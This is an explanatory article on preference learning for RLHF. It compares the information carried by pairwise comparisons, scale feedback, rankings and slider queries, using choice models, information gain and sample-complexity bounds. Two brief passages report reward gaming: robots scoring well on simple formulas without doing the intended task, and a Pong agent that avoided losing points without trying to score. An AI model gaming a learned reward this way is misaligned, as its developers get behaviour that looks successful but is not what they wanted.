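# Pairwise Comparisons and Richer Preference Queries: How Much Each Tells a System Learning a Human Objective

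## Learning a hidden objective by asking questions

Preference learning is the study of how a system can work out what a person wants from the choices they make. The system has to learn an objective, or utility function, which gives every option a number for how good it is for that person. Researchers call this a reward function when it is used to train a machine. The person never states the function but answers questions about options, and the system looks for a function that would explain the answers.

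For many tasks, nobody can write the objective down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task often produces a robot that scores well without doing what the person wanted. The person could demonstrate the task instead, but it is hard to show a machine with many joints and a non-human body how to move. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, adds that human demonstrations are often poor even when they are possible, partly because steering a robot by remote control is awkward. Judging is easier, since someone who can neither perform a backflip nor program one can still watch two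 attempts and pick the better. The same seems to hold for text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists among the field's core intuitions the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on such judgments. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person watches pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or game player and says which is better. A neural network fits a reward function to those answers, and a learning algorithm improves the player against the fitted reward. These steps run at the same time, so new clips keep coming from the improving player. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Developers of language models later adopted the method, using written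 answers instead of clips. Collecting the comparisons remains a critical bottleneck, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs over scores because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. To score clips out of ten, a rater has to know what a ten looks like and hold that standard steady over hundreds of clips, whereas in a comparison the rater only has to judge one clip against another. It is less clear whether comparisons are also better for the learner. The same team tried a simulated rater that reported the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that the network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, where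 the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The case for pairs therefore rests mostly on their being easier for people to answer, and on convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says pairwise comparison has survived because it is simple and maps naturally onto probabilistic models of choice.

Many annotation forms record more than which of two answers a rater prefers. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales on which raters mark how much better one answer is, and notes that developers most often reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the strength of the preference, which is harmless only if the system would have learned little from it.

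### One photograph, 1,089 versions

Suppose a person is editing a photograph with two settings, brightness and contrast, each with 33 positions numbered 0 to 32. This gives 33 × 33 = 1,089 versions of the photograph and 592,416 different pairs of versions. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used a grid of this size for its two-dimensional test problems. Version (10, 20) has brightness 10 and contrast 20. The person would know a good version on sight but could not name its coordinates.

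In a pairwise comparison, the program shows two versions, say (10, 20) and (16, 12), and asks which is better. Real interfaces often let people answer without picking one. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

Scale feedback shows the same two versions and also asks how strongly the person prefers the one they chose. The program can also show more versions, such as four, and ask the person to name the best one (winner feedback) or put some or all of them in order (ranking feedback). Naming the best of four settles three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others, and a full order settles six.

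In a projective query, the program fixes a line through the grid and asks the person for the best point on it. If contrast stays at 12 and the person drags the brightness slider until the photograph looks right, their answer is one of 33 positions, and it implies that the chosen version beats the other 32 on that line. A slanted line would change brightness and contrast together. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, define the query by a starting point x and a direction ξ. The answer is the distance α that maximizes the objective at x + αξ. Their example is a molecule settling on a surface, with three coordinates for its position and three for its orientation. A chemist rotates the molecule about one axis on a screen, with the other five coordinates fixed, until it sits in the most plausible way.

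| Question | What the person sees | What the person answers | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | (10, 20) and (16, 12) | The better one | 2 |
| Scale feedback, five points | The same two | Much better, better or equal, and in which direction | 5 |
| Winner feedback | Four versions | The best one | 4 |
| Ranking feedback | Four versions | All four in order | 24 |
| Projective query | A brightness slider, contrast fixed at 12 | The best position | 33 |

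Scale feedback is the only cardinal answer in the table, meaning that it gives an amount. The others are ordinal and give only an order. Even with the slider, a person who chooses position 16 has not said how much better it is than position 15. The last column shows why richer questions are appealing. Bıyık names the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation, and a question with 33 possible answers could convey more. But the 32 comparisons implied by a slider answer come from one judgment, and a careless drag of the mouse affects many of them at once, so together they tell the system less than 32 separate answers would.

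### From utilities to answers

People do not answer perfectly, so a system needs a model of how answers depend on utilities. The standard one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. Write u(A) for the utility of option A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in utility. If (16, 12) has utility 2 and (10, 20) has utility 1, the difference is 1 and the person picks (16, 12) with probability 0.73. The probability would be 0.5 if the difference were 0 and 0.95 if it were 3. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every utility would not change any probability. The zero level of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

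Under this model, people make more mistakes on close pairs than on distant ones, so the pattern of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. If a person picks A over B 73 times in 100 and A over C 95 times in 100, then C lies about three times as far below A as B does, even though the person only ever chose between two options. If the person never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the options, unless the system knew something else about the shape of the objective.

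In an older model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, Gaussian noise is added to each utility and the person chooses the option with the higher noisy value. This gives a curve of nearly the same shape.

The Plackett-Luce model covers choices among more than two options. The chance that option A wins from a set is exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(u) over every option in the set. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking is a series of such choices, in which the person picks the best option, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. If three versions have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the first wins with probability 0.67, the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, and the correct order has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. One could use the same formula for a slider answer on the grid by treating it as a choice from 33 options,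 though Mikkola and colleagues start from Thurstone's noise instead.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in utility grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the chance of a correct answer at 0.95 and lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71. Other departures from the model are harder to correct. A person may have no preference between two photographs and answer anyway. A person may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no utility function fits. Raters of text may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex process, which seems about right.

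### How a program chooses its next question

No one will compare all 592,416 possible pairs, so a program has to generalise from a few answers. The usual tool when answers are scarce is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Here each function is a surface over the grid, whose height at each point is the utility of that version. Before the first question, many surfaces are possible, but the Gaussian process gives more probability to those in which neighbouring points have similar heights. Mikkola and colleagues use a common rule in which the correlation between the utilities of two options at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The length ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades, and the user must choose it or the program must estimate it from the data. If ℓ is 4 grid steps, the correlation is 0.97 between adjacent versions, 0.61 between versions 4 steps apart, and 0.01 between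 versions 12 steps apart.

Each answer then makes some surfaces more probable and others less, depending on how likely that answer would have been under each surface. If (16, 12) wins a comparison, its estimate rises, the estimate for (17, 12) rises almost as much, and the estimate for a version in a far corner barely changes. This gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each of the 1,089 versions, including those the person has never seen. Because the answers are choices rather than measured heights, there is no exact formula for these numbers, so programs approximate them.

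Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to find the best point of a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this using only answers to preference questions. González and colleagues call each pairwise comparison a duel, and in their experiments they start with five random duels. The program fits a Gaussian process to the results and scores every possible next duel by how useful it would be. It puts the top-scoring duel to the person, adds the answer to the data and fits the model again. It repeats this until it has used its allotted number of duels, then reports the option with the highest average probability of beating the others.

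A poor scoring rule can waste questions. If the program always picks the duel whose outcome is hardest to predict, it could present the same two equally good photographs forever, because the result stays fifty-fifty however often the person compares them. One of González and colleagues' rules avoids this by choosing duels where the model's estimate of the win probability is uncertain. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, similarly recommends questions where the model's prediction is uncertain but the person can give a clear answer. The slides measure this by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the objective from one answer.

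### Two goals and three costs

Of the two loops just mentioned, the program of González and colleagues looks for the single best option, while the one in the Stanford slides returns the whole reward function, with its uncertainty. The photographer needs only the best option. Once it is clear that dark, flat versions are bad, nobody needs to know which of them is worst, and a search can use its remaining questions near the top of the surface.

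RLHF usually needs to learn more than which option is best, because the fitted reward has to guide a learner through whatever behaviour it tries along the way, much of it mediocre. The reward failed to do this when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. It captured only part of the task, and on the game Pong the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. Learning an objective and searching for the best option also call for different tests. One checks a learned objective by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen, and a search by the true utility of the option it recommends. A type of question can do well on one test and badly on the other. The slider answer, for instance, identifies a good version but doesn't determine the order of the other 32.

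"Fewer questions" is similarly ambiguous, because questions also differ in how long they take to answer. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier work but used less than ten times as much human time, because their raters judged short clips and the earlier raters judged whole performances. A typical answer took 3 to 5 seconds. Longer clips made each comparison more helpful, but less helpful per frame of video. If, hypothetically, a pairwise answer about the photograph took 4 seconds and a slider answer took 20, the slider answer would have to be more informative than five comparisons to save time. Every claim for a richer question has to account for answering time in this way.

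People also make errors when they answer. On the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where the humans did better. Repeating a question can reduce error. For the pair in which the better photograph wins with probability 0.73, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises that probability to 0.82, provided the answers are independent. Harder questions may lead to more errors. Mikkola and colleagues warn that a line which changes many settings at once puts a greater mental burden on the person and makes useful answers harder to give. The effect of an error also depends on the type of question, since a wrong pairwise answer points the system in the wrong direction, while leaving a slider at 17 when 16 was best does almost no harm.

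## How many bits an answer can carry

Information theory makes it possible to compare a slider answer with a pairwise one before anybody has answered either. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a system gives the possibilities probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

For N equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N bits, roughly the number of times one would have to halve the list to reach a single item. If the system assigns the same probability to each of the 1,089 versions of the photograph being the person's favourite, its entropy is log₂ 1,089, or 10.1 bits. Once it has narrowed the favourite down to 33 equally likely versions, 5.0 bits remain.

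The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. The average is over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the system thinks each one is. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out, line by line, a second way to write the same quantity, which *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) had applied to preference questions. By Bayes' rule, an answer changes the probability of an objective by the same factor by which knowing the objective would change the probability of the answer. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

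information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the objective were known).

The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the objective exactly, so it reflects only the noise in the person's answers. With N possible answers, the first term is at most log₂ N and the second is never negative, so the information gain is at most log₂ N bits. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit. Fewer than 11 comparisons therefore can't guarantee finding the favourite among 1,089 versions, even if every answer is error-free.

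This limit applies to the average. Suppose the system gives A a 1% chance of winning an error-free comparison. If A wins, the answer carries 6.6 bits. But B wins 99 times in 100, and that answer carries 0.01 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits.

### Noise and foregone answers

Real comparisons fall well short of one bit. Suppose the system knows that A and B differ in utility by d but has no idea which is better. It cannot predict the answer at all, so the first term is a full bit. Under the Bradley-Terry model the person picks the better option with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. The second term is then the entropy of a coin with that bias, known as the binary entropy:

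h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The gain is 1 − h(σ(d)).

| Difference in utility, d | Chance that the better option wins | Information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The answer to the comparison of (16, 12) with (10, 20), whose utilities differed by 1, therefore carries about a sixth of a bit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives an approximation for weak signals like these. The information in bits is roughly 0.72 × p(1 − p) × V, where p is the chance that A wins and V is the variance of the system's beliefs about the difference in utility. Here p is 0.5 and V is d², which gives 0.18d², so halving the difference quarters the information. Halving the rater's attention has the same effect in Xing's model, because an inattentive rater answers as though the options were closer in utility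 than they are.

If people sometimes make mistakes, a comparison yields less than one bit even when the two options differ greatly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, in which case no comparison can yield more than 0.71 bit.

A comparison also provides little information when the system can already predict the answer. For a pair that differs by 2, the answer provides 0.47 bit if the system has no idea which option is better, 0.10 bit if it is already 95% sure, and 0.02 bit if it is 99% sure. After a few dozen answers about the photograph, the system will be able to predict the answer for most random pairs, because they will compare a decent version with one that the person obviously dislikes.

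A single choice also reveals almost nothing about the size of a difference. Xing analysed 31,854 answers from 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. One answer carried 0.33 bit about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bit about how much closer, while the response time carried 0.035 bit about how much closer. A system can still estimate the size from the pattern of errors, as the previous section described, but it needs many answers. The task had right answers and involved no preferences, so the exact figures may not apply to preferences, but a choice between two options would have the same weakness.

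### Questions that are easy for the person

A question has a high information gain when the first term is large and the second is small. Choosing questions by this rule therefore favours the kind that Stanford's slides recommend, which are hard for the system to predict but easy for the person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compares the rule with an older one, volume removal, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate objectives. In its example, a household robot must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would cut that range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but those speeds are too close for anyone to tell apart.

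They also prove that volume removal can give its best possible score to a question that teaches the system nothing. The score for a question with K options can never exceed 1 − 1/K, and a question that offers the same option K times reaches that maximum because the person picks each copy with probability 1/K. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the programs searching for the top-scoring question tended to get stuck on other, more useful ones. Under information gain, a question with K identical options scores zero, because the system and the person are both completely unsure of the answer and the second term cancels the first.

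In simulations of four robot tasks, the system learned the objective from fewer answers with the information-gain rule than with volume removal, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues then asked each participant 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, and 12 took part in a third task with a real robot arm. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, where the team also asked about the end result, people preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

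Xing's approximation reconciles the rule with Fisher information, another common measure that Stanford's slides also use to rate comparisons. Fisher information depends on p(1 − p) and peaks when the person is equally likely to choose either option, so by itself it seems to favor the coin-flips that Bıyık and colleagues warn against. Xing's approximation multiplies p(1 − p) by the variance V. For two identical photographs, p is 0.5, but the difference is known to be zero, so V and the gain are both zero. A close call is worth asking about only if the system's estimate of the difference is still uncertain. Late in a search, most of the remaining questions are close calls of this kind, and they are hard for the person as well.

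The same rule works for richer questions. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) used it to choose sets of objects for people to rank by similarity to a reference object. They also point out that the second form of the formula is more practical because it needs only the program's current model. The first form needs an updated model for each order that might come back, which means 24 models for a ranking of four objects.

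Researchers still choose comparisons this way. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) does so to personalise vibration patterns, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does so to teach robots. Bıyık and colleagues also derived a stopping rule, which subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. To set the penalty, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth, because the mathematics doesn't determine that value.

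The rule depends on an accurate model of the person. If the model predicts that a question will be easy, but the person overlooks the difference that matters, the answer will not provide the expected gain. The rule also does not always lead to the fewest questions, because it scores each one by its own answer and ignores how that answer would improve later questions. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied assistive robots whose effect on the wearer is unknown until the wearer tries a setting. The program may then be unable to set up a promising comparison, because it cannot tell which setting would produce the outcome it wants to ask about. In their simulations, the system learned more efficiently when it scored each trial by how far it would reduce uncertainty over a range of future comparisons than when it used plain information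 gain.

### Ceilings for richer answers

The argument that limits a comparison to one bit applies to every kind of answer. An answer can carry at most log₂ of the number of possible answers, which is log₂ k bits for choosing the best of k options, log₂(k!) bits for ranking all k, and log₂ M bits for a projective answer with M distinguishable positions.

| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling, bits | Pairwise results it implies |
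|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Five-point scale feedback | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 |
| Slider with 33 positions | 33 | 5.0 | 32 |

Each of the last four answers implies more comparison results than it carries bits, because the results overlap. Six separate comparisons among four photographs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with an order. If the person has put A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A and C adds no information.

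An experiment in *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check on whether answers that can carry more bits reduce the number of questions proportionally. A program learned to separate positive from negative words, using simulated annotators built from human ratings. An annotator could label one word (at most 1 bit), pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it (at most 3 bits), or rank four words and mark where the positive ones end (at most 6.9 bits). To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. Compared with labels, picks cut the number of questions by a factor of 2.8 and rankings by a factor of 6.9, close to the factors of 3 and 6.9 by which their maximum bits exceed a label's.

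The order changes when answering time is counted. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated from a separate study with people that a label takes 4.4 seconds, a pick 6.5 and a ranking 17.3. At those speeds, the totals are about 95 minutes for labels, 51 for picks and 55 for rankings. They therefore propose maximising bits per second instead of bits per question.

The simulated annotators followed the same choice model that the program assumed. With other sets of options, the gain can fall far below the ceiling. Suppose one option is better than all the others by 2 units of utility, the others are equally good, and the system does not know which one is best. Under the Plackett-Luce model, asking for the winner yields 0.47 bit with two options, 0.68 with four and 0.68 with five. With 33 options it yields only 0.29, although the ceiling has risen to 5.0. Each extra option gives the person another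 chance to choose wrongly, and with enough options the mistakes outweigh the benefit of having more possible answers.

### Is a slider answer worth infinitely many comparisons?

Mikkola and colleagues describe a projective query as "equivalent to infinite pairwise comparisons along a projection". The answer does imply infinitely many comparisons, since the chosen point is preferred to every other point on a continuous line. But all of these comparisons follow from one number, the chosen position. On the photograph's grid, the answer carries at most 5.0 bits. A finer slider adds little, since doubling the number of positions doubles the number of implied comparisons but raises the maximum by only one bit.

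The ceiling would be infinite only if the person could place the slider with infinite precision. In practice, it depends on how many positions they can tell apart. For example, if they were equally likely to land on any of the five positions around the true best one, the slider answer would carry about 2.7 bits.

Five comparisons cannot always replace a slider answer, because the number needed depends on what the system knows about the shape of the objective along the line. If it knows that utility rises to a single peak and then falls, comparing two neighbouring positions shows which side the peak is on, and six error-free comparisons are enough to find the best of 33. If it knows nothing about the shape, it needs 32, because every version except the best has to lose at least once. Those 32 answers carry more than 5 bits in total, but much of that information is about the order of the losing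 versions, which the photographer does not need. Noise makes comparisons less informative in both cases. Neighbouring positions are close in utility, and at a difference of 0.1 a comparison yields about 0.002 bit. A slider answer can therefore replace from half a dozen to a few dozen comparisons, and perhaps more when the person's choices are noisy.

Mikkola and colleagues cite evidence that the implied comparisons soon become redundant. Koyama and colleagues, who built an earlier slider system, counted each slider answer as only two comparisons. They had tried including more points from the line and saw no significant improvement in the search.

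### Counting questions and counting bits

Mikkola and colleagues' second argument is based on the number of questions a program could ask. If each of D settings has K positions, there are K^D options, and the number of possible pairs grows in proportion to K^(2D). With 33 positions per setting, two settings give 592,416 pairs and six give about 8 × 10¹⁷. They infer that a single comparison carries little information when there are many settings.

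A comparison carries at most one bit, however many settings there are. Adding settings increases the amount the system has to learn, but much more slowly than it increases the number of possible pairs. Naming the best option takes D × log₂ K bits, which is 10.1 for two settings and 30.3 for six, so the task triples while the number of pairs grows more than a trillionfold. The ceiling on a slider answer doesn't change either, so each kind of answer covers a smaller share of the larger task, and the ratio of the ceilings stays at 5 to 1.

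Most of the possible pairs are redundant if the options are related to one another. If they are unrelated, n options can be ranked in n! ways, so ranking all 1,089 versions of the photograph would take about 9,400 bits. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) analyzes the case where the person prefers options closer to an ideal point. If that point lies in the plane of brightness and contrast, each comparison shows which side of a line it is on. These lines divide the plane into regions, and every point in a region gives the same ranking. In d dimensions the number of regions grows only like n^(2d), so about 2d × log₂ n bits identify the ranking. For the photograph this is roughly 40 bits, which would settle all 592,416 pairs.

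Jamieson and Nowak's program benefits only if it chooses its comparisons well, because it could already infer the results of most pairs picked at random. They also assume that the program knows where the options lie and that the structure holds. A Gaussian process requires the weaker assumption that nearby options have similar utilities. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that González and colleagues had eased the problem by modelling correlations between duels.

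The argument still reflects a real difficulty. If similarity fades over about 4 grid steps, each setting has room for about 8 separate neighbourhoods. Two settings then give 64 neighbourhoods and six give 262,144, but the system learns about only two of them from a comparison, which may reveal very little about where the best option lies. This difficulty comes from how quickly similarity fades, so a coarser grid with fewer pairs would not reduce it. Sliders do better but have the same difficulty, because a line along one setting passes through only about 8 of the 262,144 neighbourhoods.

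### Half-spaces and hyperplanes

Scale feedback adds information in a different way, which is easiest to see when the objective is linear. Robotics researchers often assume that a path's utility is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, so the system only has to learn the weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compares what error-free pairwise answers and error-free scale answers reveal about those weights.

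Suppose path P is one unit faster and one unit higher than path Q. The person likes speed with weight w₁ and dislikes height with weight w₂, so the utility of P exceeds that of Q by w₁ − w₂. If the person chooses P, the system learns that w₁ − w₂ is at least zero. On a graph of w₁ against w₂, this leaves only the weights on one side of the line w₁ = w₂. With more weights, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane, and each choice leaves the half-space on one side of it.

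The person can instead answer on a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer Q) through 0 to 1 (strongly prefer P). In the model of Wilde and colleagues, the slider position ψ is proportional to the difference in utility until it reaches either end. If the person stops at 0.5, then w₁ − w₂ = 0.5β, where β is the smallest difference at which they would push the slider all the way. For a known β, the possible weights lie on a line, or on a hyperplane if there are more than two weights. If the slider is at 1, the system learns only that the difference is at least β, which leaves a smaller half-space than a plain choice would.

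The weights that fit a scale answer are always a subset of those that fit the corresponding choice. Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, for the same questions answered without error, the system's worst possible mistake is never larger with scale feedback than with choices. The proof does not give the size of any reduction.

The advantage is smaller than the step from a half-space to a hyperplane suggests, because the system does not know β, which differs from person to person, and has to learn it along with the weights. The system therefore learns little from a single answer of 0.5. If the person then stops at 0.25 on another pair, the difference there must be half as large as in the first pair, whatever β is.

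Noise also limits how much an answer can carry. A hyperplane has no volume, so an exact answer would carry unlimited information. Wilde and colleagues gave people a slider with 21 positions, which limits each answer to 4.4 bits. They estimated from a pilot with three people that answers scatter around the true position with a standard deviation of 0.35, more than a sixth of the slider's length. If the true positions are spread evenly along the slider, an answer this noisy carries about 0.9 bit, and a plain choice with the same noise would carry about 0.55 bit.

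## Theorems on how many answers are needed

The bit ceilings give a minimum number of questions, but a program may need far more. Sample-complexity theorems give the number of answers needed for a set quality of final recommendation and a set limit on how often the program may fall short of it. A lower bound is a number of answers below which every program fails on at least some objectives, and an upper bound is a number that is enough for one particular program. Most of these results give only the order of growth and leave out constant factors, so "of order n" could mean n/10 or 1,000n. Much of the disagreement about richer questions is about those factors.

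### Searches without errors

Suppose the photographer never makes a mistake and the program knows nothing about how the 1,089 versions are related. Every version except the best then has to lose at least once. A pairwise comparison rules out one version, so the search takes 1,088 comparisons. A question that asks for the best of k versions rules out k − 1, so a search among n versions takes (n − 1)/(k − 1) questions, rounded up. Showing four versions at a time takes 363 questions. Showing 33 at a time takes 34, which is 1/32 of the number of pairwise comparisons. The program could do this by showing all 33 brightness positions at each contrast setting, then showing the 33 winners together.

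### Close rivals

Errors can remove nearly all of this saving. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied programs that choose k options in each round, receive only the winner as an answer, and use earlier answers to choose the next set. The answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. The program must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, an option that would beat the best one with probability above 1/2 − ε. If ε and δ are both 0.05, it must, at least 95% of the time, find an option within about 0.2 units of utility of the best.

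On the hardest objectives, this takes at least on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) rounds, whatever k is. For the photograph, the expression comes to 1.3 million. The proof uses an objective in which one option is slightly ahead and all the others are tied, along with n − 1 variants that each raise a different tied option above the leader. A program that is usually right in every variant must distinguish each one from the original, so it has to collect evidence about every option separately.

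Larger sets don't speed this up because close rivals split the wins. Suppose the program wants to judge 32 versions against a reference version, and all 33 are nearly tied. If it shows them together, the answer compares the reference with a given rival only when one of those two wins, which has a probability of about 2/33. Across the 32 rivals, one answer therefore gives an average of 32 × 2/33, or about 1.94, comparisons with the reference, while a pairwise question gives one. The average approaches two as the set grows but never reaches it.

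The same cancellation appears in the upper bounds. One of Saha and Gopalan's algorithms shows its current favourite with k − 1 new options, repeats each set (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) times, and replaces the favourite if another option has clearly beaten it. Moving from pairs to sets of 33 cuts the number of sets from 1,088 to 34, but each set needs 16.5 times as many repetitions. With ε and δ at 0.05, the total falls from 18.6 million rounds to 9.6 million, again a factor of 1.94. Another of their algorithms, which can vary the set size, needs a number of rounds of the same order as the lower bound.

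Saha and Gopalan also give a heuristic explanation: the winner from k options carries at most on the order of ln k bits, not much more than a comparison does. This seems insufficient by itself, since the maximum for the best of 33 is five times the maximum for a pair. The rest of the explanation is that wins are split among the k options.

The same limit applies to learning the whole ranking when each answer names only the winner. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives algorithms that find a nearly correct ranking in on the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) rounds, and concludes that larger sets cannot make this faster than pairwise comparison.

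### Distant rivals

These are worst cases, made of near-ties, while many of the photographer's 1,089 versions are plainly bad. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, derived bounds that depend on the actual utilities. Write θ for the exponential of an option's utility minus the best option's utility. The best option then has θ = 1, and a rival 2 units behind has θ = 0.14. To find the exact best option from winners, a program needs at least of order the larger of these two numbers of rounds:

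ln(1/δ) × the sum of θ/(1 − θ)² over all rivals

ln(1/δ) × n/k

The first is the number of answers needed to distinguish the best option from the others, and it does not depend on k. The second is the number needed to show every option often enough, and it shrinks as k grows, much as the number needed with error-free answers does. The table applies the bound to 1,089 versions, where one is best and the other 1,088 are equally good. It leaves out the factor ln(1/δ) and the unknown constant.

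| Lead of the best version, in utility | Chance that it beats one rival | Lower bound, pairs | Lower bound, best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 10.9 million | 10.9 million |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 545 | 197 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 545 | 33 |

Larger sets start to help somewhere between a lead of 1 and a lead of 2. At a lead of 4.6, sets of 33 lower the bound by a factor of 16.5, about half the saving when answers contain no errors. The program in the 2019 paper needs a number of answers within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. It discards each option as soon as the evidence allows, so it spends few rounds on bad options.

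A real search contains both kinds of rival. Large sets should help at the start, when most versions are bad and a good one stands out. They lose their advantage near the end, when only good versions remain, and the close rivals account for most of the rounds.

### Ranking the best m

Asking for a ranking takes fewer rounds than asking for only the winner, even when the rivals are close. If the person ranks the best m of the k options, Saha and Gopalan's lower bound on the number of rounds falls to order (n/(mε²)) ln(1/δ), and their algorithms match it up to logarithmic factors. Ranking the best ten therefore takes about a tenth as many rounds as naming the winner.

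This is because the Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks. Each pick provides at most about as much evidence as naming one winner, so m picks provide at most about m times as much. In the simulations in Saha and Gopalan's later paper, doubling m roughly halved the number of rounds. The n/k term remains because the system must still show each option.

This result assumes that a person makes the fifth pick as carefully as the first, given the options that remain. It also measures the saving in rounds rather than time. A person who ranks ten options makes about ten choices, and if each takes as long as naming a winner, the tenfold reduction in rounds saves no time. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' study, rankings likewise required fewer questions than picks but saved no time.

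### Scores or comparisons

A score is a cardinal answer, so it can convey an amount, which no single comparison can. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) worked out how accurately a system can estimate the utilities of all the options from each kind of answer. They assume that a score is the true utility plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c, and that a comparison follows Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σ on the difference in utilities. The utilities lie between −B and B and average zero, and the system knows B and σ. It spreads a large number of answers, T, evenly over the n options when asking for scores, or over all the pairs when asking for comparisons.

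Their Theorem 1 concerns the average squared error per option, on the worst objective and with the best method of estimation. With scores it is

σ_c² × n/T.

With comparisons it lies between

0.0008κ × σ² × n/T and (5/κ²) × σ² × n/T,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling the number of options doubles the error for either kind of answer, and doubling the number of answers halves it. A score's extra detail therefore gives it no advantage that grows with the size of the problem.

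This works because the pattern of errors in noisy comparisons reveals the size of a difference, so averaging many yes-or-no answers provides much the same information as averaging scores.

The equal rates don't determine whether comparisons or scores are better in practice. If B and σ are both 1, κ is about 0.022, so the upper constant is about 10,000 and the lower one about 0.00002. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if the noise in a score exceeds 100, and for scores only if the noise is below 0.004. Since the utilities run only from −1 to 1, almost every realistic case falls between these two thresholds.

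Standard large-sample theory gives a much narrower range. When two options are tied, a comparison provides 64% of the information in a direct measurement of their difference with the same noise. When they are 2 units apart, the largest difference possible here, it provides 13%. The factor in front of n/T is therefore between about 0.8 and 3.8 for comparisons, against 1 for scores with σ_c = 1. The constant of 10,000 thus comes from a loose proof and is a poor guide to how informative comparisons are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) also reports small factors, between 0 and 9, in simulations with B and σ equal to 1.

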